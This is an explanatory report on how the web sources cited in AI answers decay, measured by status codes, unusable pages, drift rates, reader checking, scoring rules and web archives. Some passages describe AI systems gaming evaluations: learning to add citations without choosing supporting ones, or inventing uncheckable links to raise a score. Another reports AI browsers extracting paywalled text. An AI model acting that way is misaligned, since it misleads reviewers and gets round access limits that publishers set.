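### How Zhang checked the pages

The check had four steps:

1. A simple program requests each address and follows any redirects.
2. A browser without a visible window loads the same address, runs the page's scripts and saves the text. The median time for this was 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple program.
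3. A language model reads the start of each page that arrived with status 200 and assigns it to one of seven types.
4. The same model judges whether the stored passage supports the claim, and then whether the current page does. It sees the 4,000 characters of the simple program's copy that best match the claim and the passage.

A pair counts as silent drift if the stored passage supported the claim and the current page has its main content but no longer supports the claim.

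The seven types show how much a "successful" response can vary. These are the model's labels for all 4,560 pages that the simple program received with a 200, including replies to made-up addresses:

| Type | What the program received | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The article, listing or other text it asked for | 3,575 |
| Shell | Menus and an empty frame that scripts would fill in | 354 |
| Error or substitute | An error message or a different page, such as the home page | 341 |
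| Challenge | A test for bots | 159 |
| Block | A refusal | 83 |
| Parked | A placeholder on an unused domain | 27 |
| Consent wall | A cookie or privacy notice without the article | 21 |

Zhang treated the last six types as unusable and also set aside pages of the first type if the simple program received less than half of the sentences and figures that the browser did. That limit is lenient for checking a single fact. About 17% of the pages that both programs could read were missing more than a tenth of their text in the simple version, and the missing text might contain the date or percentage being checked.

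Another AI model, Anthropic's Claude, reviewed 300 of the labels, and Zhang then labeled 60 of those pages without seeing either model's answer. Zhang and Claude agreed on whether a page was usable in 47 of the 57 cases that could be decided. They discussed the other ten and settled all of them in Claude's favor, mostly because Zhang had judged the page in the browser instead of the text the simple program received. Because Claude took part in the discussion, the original 47 out of 57 is the better measure of agreement.

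Zhang reports no such check for the model's verdicts on support, and its verdicts seem to have been stricter than the experts'. The model classified the stored passage as supporting the claim in only about 39% of the pairs whose page returned a 200. The difference probably comes partly from claims with partial support and partly from stored passages that leave out some of what the expert read. The drift figures cover only this 39%.

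### From 21.9% to 5.8%

Counting error pages, substitute pages and parked domains behind a 200 raises the share of dead addresses from 11.8% to 16.0%.

The simple program received a 200 response for 52.6% of the pairs. Dead addresses accounted for 11.0%, and the remaining 36.4% failed for other reasons, such as blocks and lost connections. After Zhang removed the unusable pages, the program could check only 40.5% of the pairs against a live source.

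The unusable pages had an even larger effect on the measured drift. In 1,254 pairs, the stored passage supported the claim and the address returned a 200. A checker that treated every 200 as a usable page would conclude that 274 of these sources (21.9%) no longer supported the claim. But 217 of the 274 were unusable pages. Excluding the unusable pages, 57 of 981 pairs (5.8%) had drifted.

Suppose an answer from 2023 cites a journal article for the side effects of a drug. Three years later, a citation checker requests the article, and the publisher's server returns a 200 (success) status with a short page titled "Client Challenge", which tests whether the visitor is a bot. The checker's language model finds nothing about the drug on that page, so the checker wrongly records that the source has changed and no longer supports the claim, even though a person who clicks the link gets the original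 article.

Blocks and challenges accounted for 73 of the 217 false cases. Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer were responsible for two-thirds of the blocks and challenges among the cited sources. An AI system that cites many scientific papers could therefore look much less reliable than one that cites open websites, even if none of its sources had changed.

Another 96 of the 217 were error pages, substitute pages or parked domains. A person would usually find these sources missing too, so they should be counted with the dead links. The remaining 48 were shells or incomplete pages, which a normal browser might have shown in full.

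The 5.8% is uncertain in both directions. In the review, about a third of the pages the model had labeled unusable were usable. If that also holds for the 273 pairs Zhang removed from the drift count, about 91 of them had readable pages. The model still found support in 56 of the 273, so perhaps 35 of the removed pairs were real drift, which would raise the rate to about 8.6%. The rate could also be too high, because the model read only part of each page and could have missed support elsewhere on a page that had not changed.

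Treating every page that returns a 200 status as usable can also distort comparisons between AI systems. Some of the 2023 answers used sources from Google's search engine, and others used Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. The apparent drift was 12% to 17% for the Google answers and 30% to 33% for the Sphere answers. With the unusable pages removed, the ranges were 4% to 5% and 6% to 10%. Each of these smaller figures is based on 6 to 26 cases, so there may be little difference left.

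Simple rules catch most unusable pages. Zhang's best combination flagged a page if it had fewer than 930 characters, resembled the site's reply to a made-up address, or was a home page returned for a link to a deeper page. These rules found 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Apparent drift was still 10.2% after this filtering, because real drift is so rare that a modest number of missed error pages can nearly double the count. The urlhealth tool makes no such check.

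### Why the scholarly figure was 76%

Jones and colleagues counted any edit to the text when they found that 76% of pages had changed, whereas Zhang counted only changes that removed support for a claim.

About 75% of the pages cited in that study's 2012 articles had changed after three years, roughly the same interval as Zhang's. If the pages behind the AI answers changed about as often, only one in 13 changed pages stopped supporting the claim. This ratio is rough because the two sets of pages come from different decades and subjects.

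The study of New York Times links is a better match for Zhang's measure, because its reviewers also looked for lost information and found that 25% of the working links from 2009 had drifted. If a share $d$ of sources drifts over $t$ years at a constant rate, the share that drifts each year is

$$1-(1-d)^{1/t}$$

Silent drift affected about 2.0% of Zhang's pairs a year and about 2.6% of the newspaper links, assuming that the reviewers opened the links in 2020. People judged one set and a language model judged the other, so the similar rates give some reason to believe that silent drift affects around 2% to 3% of cited pages a year. This estimate may not hold for pages that change by design, such as weather forecasts and price lists.

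The example at the start assumed heavier losses, with 80% of addresses working after three years and the relevant part intact on 75% of those pages. Zhang's results suggest values closer to 84% and 94%. With those values, the reviewer's chance of confirming a sentence falls from 35% to 28%, rather than to 21%. The 84% is probably a little too high, since some of the addresses that failed for other reasons must be dead too.

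### What programs and people can open

Since many sites block only programs, a person could check more than the 40.5% of pairs that Zhang's simple program could. If a person could open every page that wasn't dead or replaced, the share would be about 84%. The true share is between the two and depends largely on how many pages charge for access.

*Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) compared what 26 people and several automated browsers encountered on the same pages of popular websites. Beyond the front page, the sites refused people at most 0.4% of the time and browsers controlled by Playwright, a common automation tool, 3.9% to 7.2% of the time. They refused a version of Playwright that hides signs of automation far less often. They never refused browsers operated by AI agents on these pages; those browsers did not use Playwright for navigation.

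Testing a checker on front pages can therefore be misleading. In a larger test by Sakib and colleagues, sites refused one standard automated browser on 0.2% of front pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages it visited. AI citations often lead to pages deep within a site, but a checker that opens only one page per site might trigger fewer refusals than this browser did. The researchers counted only 403 and 429 error codes, so their figures exclude block pages returned with a 200 code.

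A single word in a browser's request can determine whether a site blocks it. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser setups. The sites blocked Chromium running without a visible window 15.2% of the time, and each of the other setups about 7% of the time. The researchers then removed the label "HeadlessChrome", which Chromium uses to identify itself in that mode, and returned to the sites that had blocked only that setup. Of the 784 that answered, 590 now let the browser in. Two auditors who check the same AI answer on the same day could therefore report different numbers of unavailable sources because of their software.

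Some programs also skip pages voluntarily. Zhang's programs obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website specifies which pages automated visitors may request. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file excluded at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* reports that 71% of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites block at least some of the bots that AI systems use for live searches.

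An automated checker that follows these rules may be able to open a conspiracy site but not a newspaper that contradicts it. If its operators counted pages it could not open as failed citations, an AI system could improve its score by citing worse sources. The effect depends on the name the checker uses, because many rules apply only to particular AI bots.

A program can sometimes retrieve the text of a paywalled article that a reviewer without a subscription cannot read. Some publishers send the full article to the browser and cover it with a request to subscribe, which hides the text from people but not from software. Others send the article only after the reader logs in. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) describes a test in which two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, retrieved a 9,000-word subscriber-only article from the *MIT Technology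 Review*, which uses the first kind of paywall.

AI models accessed through their programming interfaces can cite paywalled pages. In a study of Canadian journalism, Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, found that models cited paywalled articles directly and reproduced long passages word for word. They infer that some search tools may reach text that a paywall hides from people. An automated checker with the same access could confirm the AI's claim while a human reviewer saw only the headline and a request to pay.

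What a page shows can also vary by the visitor's country. A study of Cuba, whose abstract is reproduced in Schneier's blog post *The Scale of Geoblocking by Nation*, found 546 blocked domains among 10,000 popular ones. Of these, 88% gave no reason for the block, and in 32 cases the block page came with a 200 status code. A reviewer in one country may therefore be unable to confirm a claim from a page that an AI system's server in another country could read. Zhang tested from a single location, so repeating the test elsewhere could produce different rates of blocking.

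Zhang recommends that automated checkers report what they received, such as a challenge or a substitute page, instead of only a status code. A person could then open the pages the program could not read, and the program's failure would not count against the source.

### What a working link says about support

A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues scored link access, relevance and factual support separately. Their program split each AI-written report into sentences and matched them with links. They then used a language model to judge whether each cited page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts. A sentence failed the test for factual support if the page contradicted it, did not mention the fact or left the matter uncertain.

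These are the results for the 11 commercial models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
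| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Working links and relevant pages are both poor guides to whether a source supports a claim. GPT-5 Mini had a slightly higher share of working links than Claude Opus 4.5 but half the share of supported claims. GPT-5.4 was among the best at choosing pages on the right topic, yet more than half of its claims failed the factual test.

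As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, the two models tested. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine many sources. The figures for the lowest limit may be based on few citations, but the decline continues over most of the range.

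The test may be too harsh because the program applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. A link intended only for the last sentence would then fail on the others. But a reader can't tell which sentences a link is meant to support either, so some of these failures are still a problem for a reviewer.

Automated tools that look for drift can also miss a change of fact when the topic stays the same. In *SemLink*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognize links whose target no longer fits. It compares the text in and around a link with the page's title, headings and keywords. The model runs about 47 times faster than GPT-5.2 and can detect that a home page has replaced a press release. But it would miss a corrected percentage in the middle of an article, because the text it compares would stay the same.

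Together, the two kinds of measurement help with a practical question. A reviewer opens a three-year-old citation and finds a normal page that doesn't support the claim. Did the page change, or was the AI wrong from the start? Let $s$ be the share of claims that the page supported at first, and $d$ the share of those that have since lost their support. If no page has gained support in the meantime, the chance that the page changed is

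$$\frac{s\,d}{s\,d+(1-s)}$$

With Zhang's 5.8% for $d$, the chance is 16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4% for GPT-5 Mini, so a reviewer who blamed either system would usually be right. But the chance depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If a future system's sources supported 95% of its claims at first, the page would have changed in about half of such cases, and the reviewer would need an old copy of the page to tell which explanation was correct.

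## How does source decay affect the people who check AI output?

An old copy of a page helps only people who look for the source, and few readers of AI answers do. The 1% click rate cited earlier for links in Google's AI summaries comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an analysis of the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 12,600 of their nearly 69,000 different Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one.

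The researchers reran people's March searches in April and recorded up to three sources from each new summary, without seeing the original summaries. They would have missed a click on a fourth source, or on one that had since dropped out of the summary, so the true click rate may be a little above 1%. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

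People rarely click references even when their task is to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The instructions did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students hovered over references more often than they clicked, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to compare chatbots, but the low overall click rate fits the other evidence.

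In surveys, people describe themselves as more careful than click data suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The survey and the click data can both be right, because someone who occasionally runs a fresh search to confirm an answer verifies it without clicking the AI's links.

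People differ widely in how much they check AI output. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants checked every answer and others never checked, and their existing trust in chatbots explained this difference better than the answers did. If real users behave the same way, source decay mostly affects a minority who check a lot. The participants earned only £0.10 per question, though, so a professional reviewer might check more.

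### Links that nobody opens

A link can affect readers who never open it, because it makes the answer look well supported. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this in the spring of 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google AI search's answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same answers without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase.

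Li and Aral also replaced one link with a broken one in five of the answers, and with a link to an irrelevant page in two others. Each participant saw a random mix of answers with intact and damaged links. A broken link lowered trust by 0.02 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.01.

It isn't clear how many participants found the broken link, because Li and Aral counted clicks anywhere on the page, including those needed to fill in the ratings. Most participants may never have tried the link, and the other references in the answer may have reassured those who did. So we can learn little from the experiment about how a reviewer reacts to a dead link, though it suggests that ordinary readers won't notice one.

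In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask a chatbot ten questions. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links from a web search for their own answer, while others got random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones.

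Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Even this seems to have affected their ratings. When people checked random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check, which would also lower the average. Checking this way can't reveal decay, though, because a dead link to a well-known newspaper looks the same as a working one.

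Votes between competing AI systems show a similar pattern. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people put their own questions to two anonymous search systems and voted for the better answer. Across more than 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether the cited pages supported the claims. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. This is only a correlation, since systems that cite more may also write better answers. But a model trained on such votes could learn to add citations without learning to choose good ones.

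### How long does one check take?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, timed 162 people as they checked 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by a second AI.

The average time and accuracy come from the study. The last column is a calculation from two of its figures, the share of judgments that were correct ($C$) and the share of answers that people accepted ($A$). If 30% of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people caught is

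$$k=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{C-A}{0.6}$$

| What people had | Seconds per check | Correct judgments | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 41% |

People with the AI explanation were fastest but missed more than half of the errors. They still did well overall because they accepted almost every correct answer. The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the second AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. Even so, a reviewer who can't open a source and asks another AI about it could miss errors in the same way.

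The paragraphs worked nearly as well as the full article, except possibly for answers that summarized or listed several things. People with the full article seemed to do somewhat better on those, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Checking takes longer when people have to find the evidence themselves. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) tested this with data-heavy articles, not AI answers. Its 22 participants spent an average of 24 minutes reaching six verdicts each, or about four minutes per verdict, including reading time. Of the claims they judged, they labeled 11.3% "unverifiable".

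An average report from Google's research agent has 113 links. Checking them all would take a reviewer almost an hour and a half at 46 seconds each, or about seven and a half hours at four minutes each. Neither study measured how long it takes to search for the title, try an archive or look for another source when a link is dead. Nobody else seems to have measured it either, although this extra time is the most direct way decay affects reviewers.

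### What raters saw when AI systems learned to cite

Human checking also became part of how AI systems learn. In training from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use those predictions to improve the first model. If raters can't check a citation, they may prefer an answer that contains a bad one.

Two early systems avoided this problem by saving the evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to search the web and quote from pages as it read. Each time it quoted a page, the system saved the extract with the page's title and domain name. Raters then compared two answers, each with its own extracts. The researchers provided the extracts to spare raters "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". The saved extracts also let raters judge an answer even if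 the page had since changed or disappeared.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gave each answer as a claim, the title of a document and a quotation restricted to the document's exact words. Raters decided whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. If they needed any other information to be convinced, they had to mark the answer as unsupported. Menick and colleagues point out that Google's LaMDA, by contrast, showed only a web address.

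The full page remains useful even when the quotation has been saved, because the quotation may be misleading. GopherCite sometimes selected misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and a rater who saw only the extract might not notice.

Later products have mostly given users links. Eight of the nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 showed clickable links, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference. The preview may not show the passage the model relied on. The large AI companies do not seem to have published what paid raters see today.

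People voted in *Search Arena* soon after asking their questions, so few of the links they saw would have had time to decay. But to check whether the citations supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues had to download the cited pages afterwards. They checked only 800 conversations, partly because they had trouble with those downloads. Anyone repeating the analysis in a few years will need the same pages to be online and unchanged.

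### What to do with a source that won't open

Suppose an auditor checks 100 citations from AI answers that are three years old. (The numbers are invented, and the reasoning does not come from a published audit.) The auditor can open only 80 of the sources and finds that 58 of them support the AI's claims. Of the 20 that won't open, 12 supported the claims when the AI wrote the answers, but the auditor can't know this. The AI's true score was therefore 70%.

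There are three simple rules for handling the 20 missing sources:

- Count them as failures. The score is 58 out of 100, or 58%.
- Count them as passes. The score is 78 out of 100, or 78%.
- Leave them out. The score is 58 out of 80, or 72.5%.

The AI's score varies by 20 points depending on the rule, and none of the rules gives the right score. Leaving out the missing sources comes closest, but only because they had supported their claims about as often as the other sources. It would give exactly the right score if the two rates were equal, which is unlikely if small sites, old pages or particular subjects disappear more often.

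The choice of rule also affects comparisons between systems. Suppose the AI in the example tends to cite small, old websites. The table compares it with an AI that cites large, stable sites and another that invents a fifth of its links.

| AI system | True score | Sources that open | Missing = failure | Missing = pass | Missing left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites small, old sites | 70% | 80 | 58% | 78% | 72.5% |
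| Cites large, stable sites | 70% | 95 | 67% | 72% | 70.5% |
| Invents a fifth of its links | 58% | 80 | 58% | 78% | 72.5% |

Counting missing sources as failures puts the system that cites small sites nine points behind the one that cites large sites, although they were equally accurate. If developers used this score in training, their model might learn to avoid local newspapers and personal websites even when they were the best sources. Counting missing sources as passes is worse, because the system that invents links then scores higher than the one that cites real pages on large sites, and a model could raise its score by citing more pages that nobody can check.

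An auditor might check 100 links from each of two AI systems and find 80 open pages and 20 dead links in both sets. If one system cited small sites that have since gone offline and the other invented links, no rule can tell them apart without more information about the missing sources. If the auditor leaves the dead links out, the final score won't show that a fifth of the evidence was missing.

A better approach is to report the missing sources separately and give a range. If a share $u$ of the sources is missing and a share $p$ of the rest support their claims, the true score is between

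$$(1-u)\,p \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,p+u$$

Here the range is 58% to 78%. Checking more citations won't narrow it. With 10,000 citations instead of 100, the margin of error from random sampling would fall from about nine points to one, but the 20-point gap would remain. Finding even some of the missing sources does help. If the auditor recovered copies of ten of them and six supported their claims, the range would shrink to 64% to 74%. (The range also assumes that the pages that did open still say what they used to. Silent drift would make the AI look worse than it was.)

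Studies treat missing sources differently. GopherCite's raters had to count an answer as unsupported if the evidence they were shown was not enough. Ouyang and Narechania scored references from one to four on each of five criteria. They gave inaccessible or invented references the minimum for accuracy and relevance, and judged the other three criteria from whatever information was available. A reference to a page that nobody could open could therefore get 14 points out of 20, more than the average of 11.65 for references from Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS.

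Someone who has to act on a single claim faces a different decision from an auditor scoring a system. If the only source cited for a drug dose won't open, a doctor should treat the dose as unconfirmed and look for another source. An auditor shouldn't record this as an AI error, because a source that won't open doesn't show that the AI made a mistake.

### Who does the extra work?

An AI can attach a link almost instantly, but whoever doubts the claim has to check it. Judges have described this burden in cases where lawyers cited invented decisions. Bloomberg Government reports that Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, of one of the busiest US federal courts, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case. The judge wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". In New York, magistrate judge Lee Dunst found that five cases in a motion did not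 exist, and then had to research the law on lawyers' misuse of AI, although the original dispute was a routine procedural one.

Neither judge said how many hours this took. The best indication of the cost is what courts have ordered lawyers to repay. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations.

These cases involve fabricated citations rather than source decay. A vanished web page could be harder to deal with because the web has no register to look it up in. If a real page has disappeared, nobody has necessarily done anything wrong, so the person who spent an afternoon looking for it may have nobody to bill for the time.

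Dead links may also make people less willing to check. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed AI links to websites that were fake or did not exist, and another said they might not check sources when in a rush. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and no study here tested whether people check less after finding dead links.

### Is decay a minor problem if hardly anyone looks?

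If people open only 1% of links, they can encounter decay in at most 1% of them in everyday use. Designers who want more people to catch errors would gain far more by getting readers to check sources than by keeping old pages online. This objection is correct for someone reading a newly generated answer.

But the most thorough checks, in audits, appeals and investigations, often come much later, when more of the pages have gone. How much this matters depends on how common such late checks are. Let $r$ be the share of links that readers open right away and $a$ the share of answers that somebody later audits in full. The share of all link openings that happen late is

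$$\frac{a}{a+r}$$

If $r$ is 1% and one answer in 100 gets a full audit, late openings make up half of the total. Their share rises to 91% if one answer in ten gets a full audit and falls to 9% if one in 1,000 does. Nobody seems to have measured how often people audit AI answers or how old the answers are when they do, so we can't say which share is closest to the truth.

Some disputes arise early. Opposing lawyers may read a brief within weeks, and if links have a half-life of ten years, only about 0.6% stop working in a month. Checks made years later may be rare, but a single one can decide a lawsuit or reveal a fault that affected thousands of answers.

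A late check can also go wrong when the facts have changed. One question Yazan and colleagues used was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but according to a footnote it has been Guyana since November 29. An auditor who compared the chatbot's old answer with a current web page would mark a correct answer wrong.

Source decay and readers' failure to check sources also make each other worse. When the first reader doesn't check a claim, any error remains until a later reader finds it, and that reader has fewer working sources to check. Saving the relevant passage and showing it next to the claim would help with both problems. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links, and participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment checked answers 28% faster with paragraphs than with the full article.

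## How much of the loss can web archives repair?

A reader who finds a dead link can look for a snapshot in a web archive, but will find one only if an archive copied the page while it was still online. Whoever writes the citation can remove that uncertainty by saving a copy of the page at the time, though somebody has to do this for every link.

### Finding a snapshot later

The Internet Archive checked the Pew study's addresses, including those of pages that still work. The 5.4 million addresses came from general web pages, news sites, government sites and Wikipedia references.

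| | Has a snapshot | No snapshot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page still works | 56% | 18% | 74% |
| Page is dead | 16% | 10% | 26% |
| Total | 72% | 28% | 100% |

The Wayback Machine cuts the loss from 26% of the addresses to 10%. Another 18% still work but have no snapshot, so if one of those pages goes offline before a crawler reaches it, the archive will have no copy.

About 76% of the working pages had a snapshot, compared with 62% of the dead ones, for which readers most need an archive. This is probably because short-lived pages often disappear before any crawler finds them.

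The Internet Archive's *FAQ publishers blocking the Wayback Machine* gives a lower figure of roughly 15% for the share of vanished pages that the archive has preserved, but this seems to be a mistake. About 15% of all general web pages from 2013 were dead but archived, and these made up 38% of the dead pages from that year. Across the whole sample, 62% of dead pages were archived.

Even the 62% may overstate the archive's coverage. Pew drew most of its pages from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive has loaded Common Crawl's recent collections into the Wayback Machine, so nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample have a snapshot. The 38% for 2013 may be closer to what a reader can expect for an obscure page that Common Crawl missed, although archives have also grown since then.

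Two other samples show even higher archive coverage because of how researchers chose them. The Old Dominion team took its addresses from the Wayback Machine's own index, so every dead page in that sample has an archive record, and the sample can't show how many dead pages elsewhere lack one.

The Internet Archive's researchers did not have the list of New York Times links that Harvard had used, so they made their own by collecting about 88,000 links from Times articles from 2013 that the Wayback Machine had saved. Nearly all the dead links had a snapshot, but the archive is more likely to have links from an article it saved than from one it missed.

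All of these figures count snapshots from any date, and the researchers did not check what the snapshots contained. A reviewer needs a snapshot taken close to the day the AI read the page. In the Hiberlink study of scholarly articles, only about 25% of the references had a snapshot within two weeks of publication.

If a share $d$ of the cited addresses is dead and archives hold a useful snapshot for a share $c$ of those, the loss that remains is

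$$d\,(1-c)$$

Zhang found that 16% of the addresses cited in AI answers from 2023 were dead or led to a substitute page. If any snapshot will do and $c$, the share of these lost pages that archives can replace, is 0.62, the remaining loss is about 6%. If only a snapshot from within two weeks will do and $c$ is 0.25, the remaining loss is 12%. A snapshot from a different year is probably good enough for a stable page, such as a biography of a dead mathematician, but it isn't good enough for a price list.

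### Repairs and planned crawls

Wikipedia's volunteers have automated the search for snapshots. According to the Internet Archive, a project called Turn All References Blue has fixed more than 30 million broken links on hundreds of wikis, using the Wayback Machine and two programs, InternetArchiveBot and WaybackMedic. *MegaWika 2* (Barham, May and Van Durme, 2025) counted 172 million web citations in 50 language editions of Wikipedia. The two counts cover different sets of wikis, but the repairs involve a substantial share of the links.

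No bot will repair a link in an AI's answer that someone has saved as a PDF or pasted into an email. The reader has to search for an archived copy, or a program has to do it when the reader clicks.

The Archive also tries to reach pages sooner. It follows a live feed of Wikipedia edits and several news feeds, and it has joined IndexNow, a service through which websites announce new and changed pages. It still misses many pages that require a login, sit behind a paywall, block bots or depend heavily on scripts.

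Some losses are predictable, so archives can plan for them. The Internet Archive and partner institutions copy U.S. government websites around every presidential transition, before and during the election and before and after the inauguration. The most recent crawl preserved two million videos and pages that agencies deleted in early 2025. When the State Department announced that it would remove social media posts from earlier administrations, the team rushed to copy more than 700 accounts on X, but some posts disappeared before they could be saved. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, says the team always misses material it should have included.

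### Saving a copy when citing

Zittrain, Albert and Lessig counted the Supreme Court's broken links in *Perma* (2014) and proposed a remedy in the same paper. An author or editor would save a copy of each web source when citing it, and libraries would share the work of keeping the copies. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab built the service, Perma.cc, and the Harvard Law School Library runs it with other university law libraries.

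Using it takes three steps:

1. The author pastes a web address into Perma.cc.
2. The service downloads the page and creates a new address, called a Perma Link.
3. The author puts the Perma Link in the citation, usually next to the original address.

A reader who follows a Perma Link can open either the saved copy or the live page, and can see when the author made the link. The saved copy stays the same if the original page changes or disappears, so the link protects against both content drift and link rot.

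The author can also check the new copy and delete it, which matters because some pages copy badly. CNN's pages are so hard to copy that when someone reports a failed copy, Perma.cc staff often first ask, "Is it CNN?"

Perma.cc is free for universities and for state and federal courts, including the staff who prepare opinions for publication. Others pay, and according to its user guide, an individual subscription costs $10 a month for 10 links, $25 for 100 or $100 for 500, and unused links do not carry over. Existing links keep working after a subscription ends.

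Perma.cc reports that more than 150 journals, courts and universities use its service. The University of Houston Law Center (2017) reported that its journals and other users at the university saved more than 1,300 pages in under a year. Lawyers have used Perma.cc in a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court and in a lawsuit over government surveillance of journalists. One court copied a Perma Link from a party's brief into its opinion.

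During two weeks in the autumn of 2018, Perma.cc found its links in 192 law review articles but only 24 court opinions and 16 filings. Many opinions cite no web pages, but 24 is still a small number for all U.S. state and federal courts. Law reviews have editors who check every footnote before publication, which probably explains much of the difference.

These figures describe how many people use Perma.cc and not how much loss it has prevented. Measuring that would mean taking citations of the same age, some with a Perma Link and some without, and having readers try to find the cited passage in each. If authors save a share $a$ of their sources and a share $q$ of the copies are usable, the loss falls from $d$ to

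$$d\,(1-aq)$$

Even perfect copies ($q=1$) would cut the loss by only a tenth if authors saved one source in ten.

### Robust Links and Memento

A citation that gives only the address of a snapshot has its own weakness. The archive may close, move its contents or have an outage. Klein and Van de Sompel point out that the reader would then have neither the snapshot nor, in many cases, the original address. They propose that every link carry three pieces of information, in a form that software can read:

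- the address of the live page
- the date on which the author made the link
- the address of a snapshot

A Robust Link stores extra details in the web page's code, so it looks like a normal link to a reader. A browser extension can then offer an archived snapshot as an alternative to the live page.

For the sentence about Claude Shannon's birth, a Robust Link would hold the address of the Wikipedia article, the date of the AI's search and the address of a saved copy. If the archive with that copy shut down, a program could look for another copy using just the article's address and the date.

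Programs can request old versions of web pages through Memento, a set of technical rules for this purpose. The program sends the page's original address and a date to a service called a TimeGate, which redirects the program to the snapshot closest to that date. Some TimeGates cover a single archive and others search many at once. A TimeMap lists every snapshot an archive has of the page.

Even the closest snapshot may be months or years away from the requested date. A reviewer can then apply Jones and colleagues' test by comparing the last snapshot before the AI's answer with the first one after it. Only about 30% of their references passed, but they required whole pages to match. A reviewer who needs only one fact to match, such as a birthplace or percentage, would find a match more often.

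AI companies could adopt part of this scheme with almost no effort. Their systems have the address of each source and the date they made the link, so they could add the date automatically even without saving a copy. But Chen and colleagues found that AI services rarely disclose when they retrieved a page. The date of the answer is a fair substitute for most purposes, unless the system used an old copy of the page.

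### News sites that block the archive

The Wayback Machine can save a page only if the site allows its crawlers, and a growing number of news publishers do not. In January 2026, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez, reporters at Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab, examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 (21%) disallowed at least one crawler linked to the Internet Archive. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) reported that their count had reached 382 by May, including 342 local outlets.

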